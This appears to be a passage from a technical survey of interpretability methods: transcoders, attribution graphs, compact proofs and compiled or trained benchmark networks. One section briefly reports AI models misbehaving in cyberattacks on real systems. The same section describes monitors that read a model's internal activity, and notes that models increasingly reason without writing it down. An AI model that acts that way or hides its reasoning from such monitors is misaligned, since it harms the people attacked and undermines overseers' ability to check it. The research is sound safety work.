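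Zhuo and colleagues' method keeps the total at 360 active features but learns during training how to divide them among the layers. The middle layers received more features, and the average error fell from 27.6% to 27.1%. In layers 15 to 19, the error fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A version with learned thresholds, the type that Ameisen and colleagues use, had an error of 32.2% with 452 active features. The new method also gave graphs with higher replacement and completeness scores. An average error of 27% still leaves a large part of each layer's output unexplained.

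Ameisen and colleagues tested how far errors spread by making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then comparing the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared difference between them was about 40% of the size of the true effect. The two models diverged further with each layer, as the telescoping bound allows when layers stretch the errors they receive.

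The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, but their size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause these errors, since the original model recalculates them after a change. The largest transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the MLPs' outputs better. A low reconstruction error on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well the replacement predicts the effects of an intervention.

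In another test, on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on the features after it. The rank correlation with the graph's predictions was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This result looks more favourable, but part of the agreement is built in. With attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. Only the indirect effects, where a feature changes a second feature that then changes a third, really test the explanation.

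The interventions in the case studies were also a fairly lenient test of the graphs. The researchers usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to several times the negative of their normal value, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They describe this validation as "very coarse" and say the graphs should ideally predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer.

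### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

The main criticism of cross-layer transcoders is that they can skip real steps in the computation. For example, a network might compute "(a XOR b) and (c XOR d)" in two layers. The first layer has four units, for "a and not b", "b and not a", "c and not d" and "d and not c". The second layer has one unit, which fires when two of these four are on.

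A faithful transcoder has one feature for each of the five units. Averaged over the 16 possible inputs, one first-layer feature and 0.25 second-layer features are active, for a total of 1.25. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a lookup table with twelve first-layer features, one for each input on which at least one XOR is true. Each feature supplies the correct outputs for both layers. At most one is active at a time, and the average is 0.75.

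The lookup table reconstructs both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer, in effect replacing a hierarchical explanation with a flat one. It has twelve features in total, compared with five in the faithful version, but fewer are active on average. Training favours the table over the true computation because it penalises only active features, not the length of the whole explanation. Cross-layer transcoders trained on this network did learn a lookup table of this kind.

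The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use also grows slowly as a feature contributes to more layers. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's output weights. If a feature contributes equally to 16 layers, this vector is only four times as long as it would be for one layer, because its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths for each layer. With 16 separate features, each contributing to one layer, the lengths would add up to 16 times that of one layer.

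Some evidence from Qwen3-8B is consistent with the concern that a cross-layer transcoder skips real steps in the model's computation. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, layer 16 has 14.4 active features per token and the last layer has only 0.9, because features from earlier layers supply much of the last layers' output. This doesn't prove that the transcoder skips steps, since the model may carry the same information through many layers, which cross-layer features are meant to handle.

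On the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. They acknowledge that the graph is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model.

They defend the method on practical grounds, arguing that a graph with one feature per concept is easier to read and less likely to be broken by a single missing link in a long chain. They also train the transcoder to match the MLP output at every layer, not just the final output, and hope this will limit its use of mechanisms that differ from the model's. In their intervention tests, ordinary transcoders were more accurate than theirs one layer after a change, but the errors of the largest ordinary transcoders grew slightly faster over later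 layers.

Matching every layer doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the lookup table also matches both layers perfectly. Interventions on the graph's features can also miss them, since a skipped step has no node in the graph to test. To detect a shortcut, someone would have to intervene on the original model's units, or compare the graph with one from ordinary transcoders and investigate where the two differ.

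### Features that match single neurons

Ordinary transcoders can also learn features that don't correspond to anything specific in the original MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single MLP neuron.

These "neuron features" were a minority of each transcoder's features, but they were active much more often than the rest. In the later layers of the Gemma models, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

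Neuron features were also much more likely than other features to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 32,000 features had 8,100 neuron features, and 7,600 of these (94%) had a close match in the second run. About 2,200 of the other 24,000 or so features (9%) had a close match. A graph made mostly of these other features could therefore look quite different after retraining, even though the model it explains would be the same.

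Shabalin and Piotrowski then used the neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones for each token and training a single linear map to correct the MLP's output. This method reconstructed the output less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result without the linear map.

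Neurons did worse than transcoders on some measures. For specific two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Graphs made from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs made from some, but not all, transcoders. Neurons had clear meanings mainly when they were strongly active.

Features can look meaningful without being the right variables. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For attribution graphs, one such test would be to apply the whole procedure to an untrained model and see whether the graphs look as convincing.

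### Sparse feature circuits and sparse models

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that builds similar graphs from sparse autoencoders. The method estimates how much a model's output would change if one feature took the value it has on a contrasting prompt. For subject–verb agreement, for example, it compares sentences with singular and plural subjects. Averaging over many such pairs gives one graph for the whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

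The links are only approximate, however, because the MLPs' own units still lie between the features. These graphs also contain error nodes, which represent what the features leave unexplained. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, so the features alone were not enough to do the task.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. They then take a set of simple tasks in Python code and, for each one, remove every unit the task doesn't need. The remaining circuits are about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

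One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Unlike attribution graphs, this explanation includes the reason for the attention pattern.

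The circuit consists of the model's own units, so it needs no transcoder and no error nodes. It is still an approximation, because Gao and colleagues replace the removed units with their average values. The larger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain the models that people already use. Training a cross-layer transcoder for an existing model takes far less computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 9 billion weights.

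### Anthropic's change of priorities

Attribution graphs soon spread beyond Anthropic. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several independent versions of the method, including the Circuit Tracer library for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural network mechanisms. The team now focuses on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

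Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The other reasons are current needs in safety work. Lindsey expects that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved, for instance in cyberattacks on real systems, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

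Answering such questions doesn't always require a full chain from input to output. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

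Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* as an improved way to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The lens applies a single linear map at each layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. It can identify the hidden variables that a hierarchical explanation needs, but it doesn't show how the model computes each one from earlier layers.

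## Proofs and networks whose workings are known

Tests on language models cover only a sample of inputs, and nobody has the correct explanation to compare the results with. Small networks allow two stricter checks. Researchers can use an explanation to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They can also build a network that follows a known program and see whether an explanation method recovers it.

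### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The weights suggested that the head gives more attention to larger numbers, regardless of their order, and then copies the numbers it attends to.

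Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The head puts more than 99% of its attention on the 60 when the numbers are 60, 55, 55 and 55, but only about 53% when they are 60, 59, 59 and 59. The hard cases are therefore those where the largest number is only slightly larger than the others.

Gross and colleagues turn this explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. The proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run, so they measure its length by the number of arithmetic operations. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the true accuracy.

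Brute force is the flat version of such a proof. It runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the correct answers, without mentioning any hidden variable. The bound is exact, but each number added to the list means 64 times as many inputs to run.

The next proof, called cubic, examines the head's two steps separately and checks only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the network is right on all these lists, it must also be right on lists with more than three different values. For example, its success on 9, 5, 2, 7 follows from its success on 9, 5, 5, 7, on 9, 2, 2, 7 and on the other lists of this kind. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three values.

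Shorter proofs can't go through every set of three values, so they have to use more of the explanation. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives an estimate of how many free values the explanation leaves for someone to fill in by observation. For brute force, this estimate is the size of a table with 64 output scores for every input.

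| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic proof needs about one four-millionth as many operations as brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It also scales much better. With twenty numbers instead of four, brute force would have to check 2¹²⁰ inputs, while the cubic proof would need roughly 25 times as many operations as before.

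The shortest proofs lose much more accuracy, partly because the explanation is only approximately true: attention, for instance, doesn't depend on size alone. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of proof to different networks, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores fitted the explanation better. But much of the loss comes from how short proofs handle errors.

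### How separate worst cases add up

Suppose the correct answer starts with a lead of 5 points over its closest rival, and two parts of a network then change that lead. The first part adds a variable y, which is either 0 or 10, and the second subtracts y. Each part also adds noise between −1 and 1, which depends on other inputs.

The two effects of y always cancel, so the final lead is at least 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the network is always right. A short proof might take the worst case of each part separately:

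- The first part changes the lead by at least −1, which happens when y is 0.
- The second part changes the lead by at least −11, which happens when y is 10.

Together these give a lead of at least 5 − 12 = −7, so the proof can't show that the network is ever right. The two worst cases can't occur together, because they need different values of y, but the proof misses this because it checks the parts separately. Doing so saves work. If y and the two sources of noise each had 64 possible values, checking every combination would take 262,144 steps, while checking the parts separately would take 2 × 4,096 = 8,192.

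Gross and colleagues recover much of the loss with the "mean+diff trick". For each value of y, the trick moves the average of the first part into the second part. If the noise averages zero, this average is y, so the y terms in the second part cancel and leave only noise, which is at least −1. What remains of the first part is also at least −1. The proved lead is now 3, the correct value, for about the same amount of work.

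In the real networks, this trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the reported numbers of operations and unexplained values, which are rounded, stayed the same. A bound therefore depends partly on the skill of the person writing the proof. But the trick helps only if that person knows which variables matter most to each part, and that knowledge came from studying the network.

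### Noise that compounds

The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues split the result into its main pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number, and a remainder that looks like noise and has no known structure to exploit. In the network they examined most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainder is fairly harmless.

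Computing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. The table shows the results of bounding the remainder with less computation.

| Method | Bound on the remainder |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some, and take the worst case for the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest stretch factors of the four matrices | 43 |
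| Take the worst case at every multiplication, entry by entry | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The largest stretch factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, and converting it to a difference between two scores gives 43. Like the product of Lipschitz constants for a chain of layers, this calculation assumes that the direction one matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. A bound of 43 equals about six steps between neighbouring numbers, and 2,732 is more than the whole range of scores.

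When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values, the largest difference was about 1.3, not far from the real figure. The errors therefore mostly cancel, as random errors tend to, but a proof can't assume they will. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to compound, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

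A hierarchical explanation could be accurate from end to end without having any short proof of its accuracy, so a useless bound is weak evidence against the explanation.

### Networks that do arithmetic

The transformers in that study had no MLPs, which are often the hardest part to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that has a 512-unit MLP and computes the remainder when the sum of two numbers, a and b, is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle. The layer before the MLP averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point at half the angle of a + b, and the MLP doubles the angle. But the earlier researchers had established the doubling only by running the MLP on every input.

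Yip and colleagues explain it as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each unit in the MLP supplies one rectangle. If s is half the angle of a + b and t is the angle of a possible answer, the area is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t), with φ running from −π to π.

This is largest when t equals 2s, the angle of the correct answer. The weights fit the account closely, since the angle in each unit's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights.

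The difference between the rectangles and the true area gives an error bound for the whole layer, without running through all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues count a bound as informative if the relative error is below 100%, which is a lenient standard. Still, the explanation answers part of Frosst and Hinton's objection to explaining units one by one, because it gives a short description of the layer as a whole even though no unit here has much meaning by itself.

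In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare two rival explanations. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so a brute-force check covers 14,400 pairs.

Their proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that the real network's differences could reduce it. If the lead is 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the real network must also be right. In Wu and colleagues' own explanation, the hidden units work with small sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange. This makes the lead the same for every pair, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

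The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection showed that many of the networks in this second group departed from the explanation, for example because a vector that should have been the same across hidden units varied between them.

Stander and colleagues proposed the rival explanation, that units respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. This explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. They had supported it with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where the explanation can't hold, so the interventions could have counted against it but did little to confirm it.

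The bound of 0% doesn't refute the explanation either. The units do respond to cosets, as Wu and colleagues' own account implies. The coset explanation is incomplete because it leaves many weights undetermined, so the proof has to assume the worst case for them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one may only mean that the proof was too pessimistic.

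*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But the accuracy they reward is accuracy at the task, so they reveal little about why a network makes its mistakes.

### A proof for a language model?

In these studies, researchers had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof adds up the layers' errors the same way the telescoping bound does.

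Part of each layer's own error comes from interactions between features. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU. Together they give an output of 1, but treated separately they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A proof that follows each feature separately is therefore off by 2, and a proof that considers every combination of features soon becomes too long.

The researchers tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature at each MLP unit accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to that unit. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

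The method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The crosscoder's reconstruction also gets worse with depth in ordinary measurements. Using it in the first layer recovered more than 90% of the performance lost by removing that layer's features, but using it in the last layer recovered only 13%. These measurements make no worst-case assumptions, so a better proof technique alone would not close the gap between layers.

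### Networks compiled from a program

A researcher who chooses the program before building the network knows the right hierarchical explanation in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that translates programs written in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. The tool turns operations on single tokens into MLPs and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads.

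One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", an MLP first marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. These marks are the hidden variable. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Another program sorts a list of numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's position in the sorted list, and then moves the number there.

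*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to recover such programs from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. So roughly 40% of its programs differed from the originals in ways that no test of outputs would detect. Some of these differences may be trivial, such as the order of two independent steps, but we can't tell which ones are by comparing outputs.

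Compiled networks are also unusually easy to read, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues made them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so some variables had to share them. But the parts of the network that contained only zeros remained zero.

### Networks trained to follow a program

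In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow known programs. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the program to a part of the network and trains the network to pass the interchange test described earlier.

This training can succeed even when the network also does something that isn't in the program. Suppose the program is 3x + 2, and part A of the network is supposed to hold x. Two unassigned parts hold B = x and C = −x, and the output is 3A + 2 + B + C. Because B and C cancel, the output is always correct, and replacing A's value has exactly the right effect. But replacing B's value alone changes the output, which shouldn't happen if the program fully described the network.

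Gupta and colleagues found this problem in practice. Their networks passed the interchange test on 100% of the validation cases, yet parts outside the supposed program often had large effects on the output. A wrong explanation can therefore get a perfect score on a test that intervenes only on the parts the explanation mentions.

Their stricter training also replaces the values of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues found that, after this training, replacing those values with averages or with values from other inputs had little effect, but setting them to zero still changed some outputs. This may mean the known explanations aren't entirely right, although many researchers consider setting values to zero an unreliable test.

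InterpBench contains 86 such networks. On 16 of them, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding which connections belong to the program:

- ACDC, which intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter, was among the best.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. It did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.
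- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off. ACDC clearly beat the version that switches off whole components, and also beat the version that switches off connections, though the latter was a close third overall.

An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may themselves be wrong. Testing the methods on networks whose correct circuits are known made the difference clear. However, the scores measure only how well a method finds the connections that matter, so even after a perfect score, someone may still have to work out what each part computes.

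### How far the small networks limit the lesson

Gupta and colleagues may go too far in arguing that a method that fails on their simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest models. They found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every test was passed, and this could explain why the basic gradient method did badly. The method might do better on a network with ordinary gradients.

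Success is also hard to extend to larger models. Each network in InterpBench performs only one task and has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders, whereas a language model uses shared parts for many tasks. The proofs are similarly hard to extend, because their tasks have precise right answers and few enough inputs to check the results by brute force, and because errors compounded badly even within a single attention head.

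Every network in InterpBench also has a short explanation by design. The benchmark can therefore show that a method finds a short explanation when one exists, but not that it would report when none does. Testing that would require networks that can be shown to have no short explanation, which are much harder to build.
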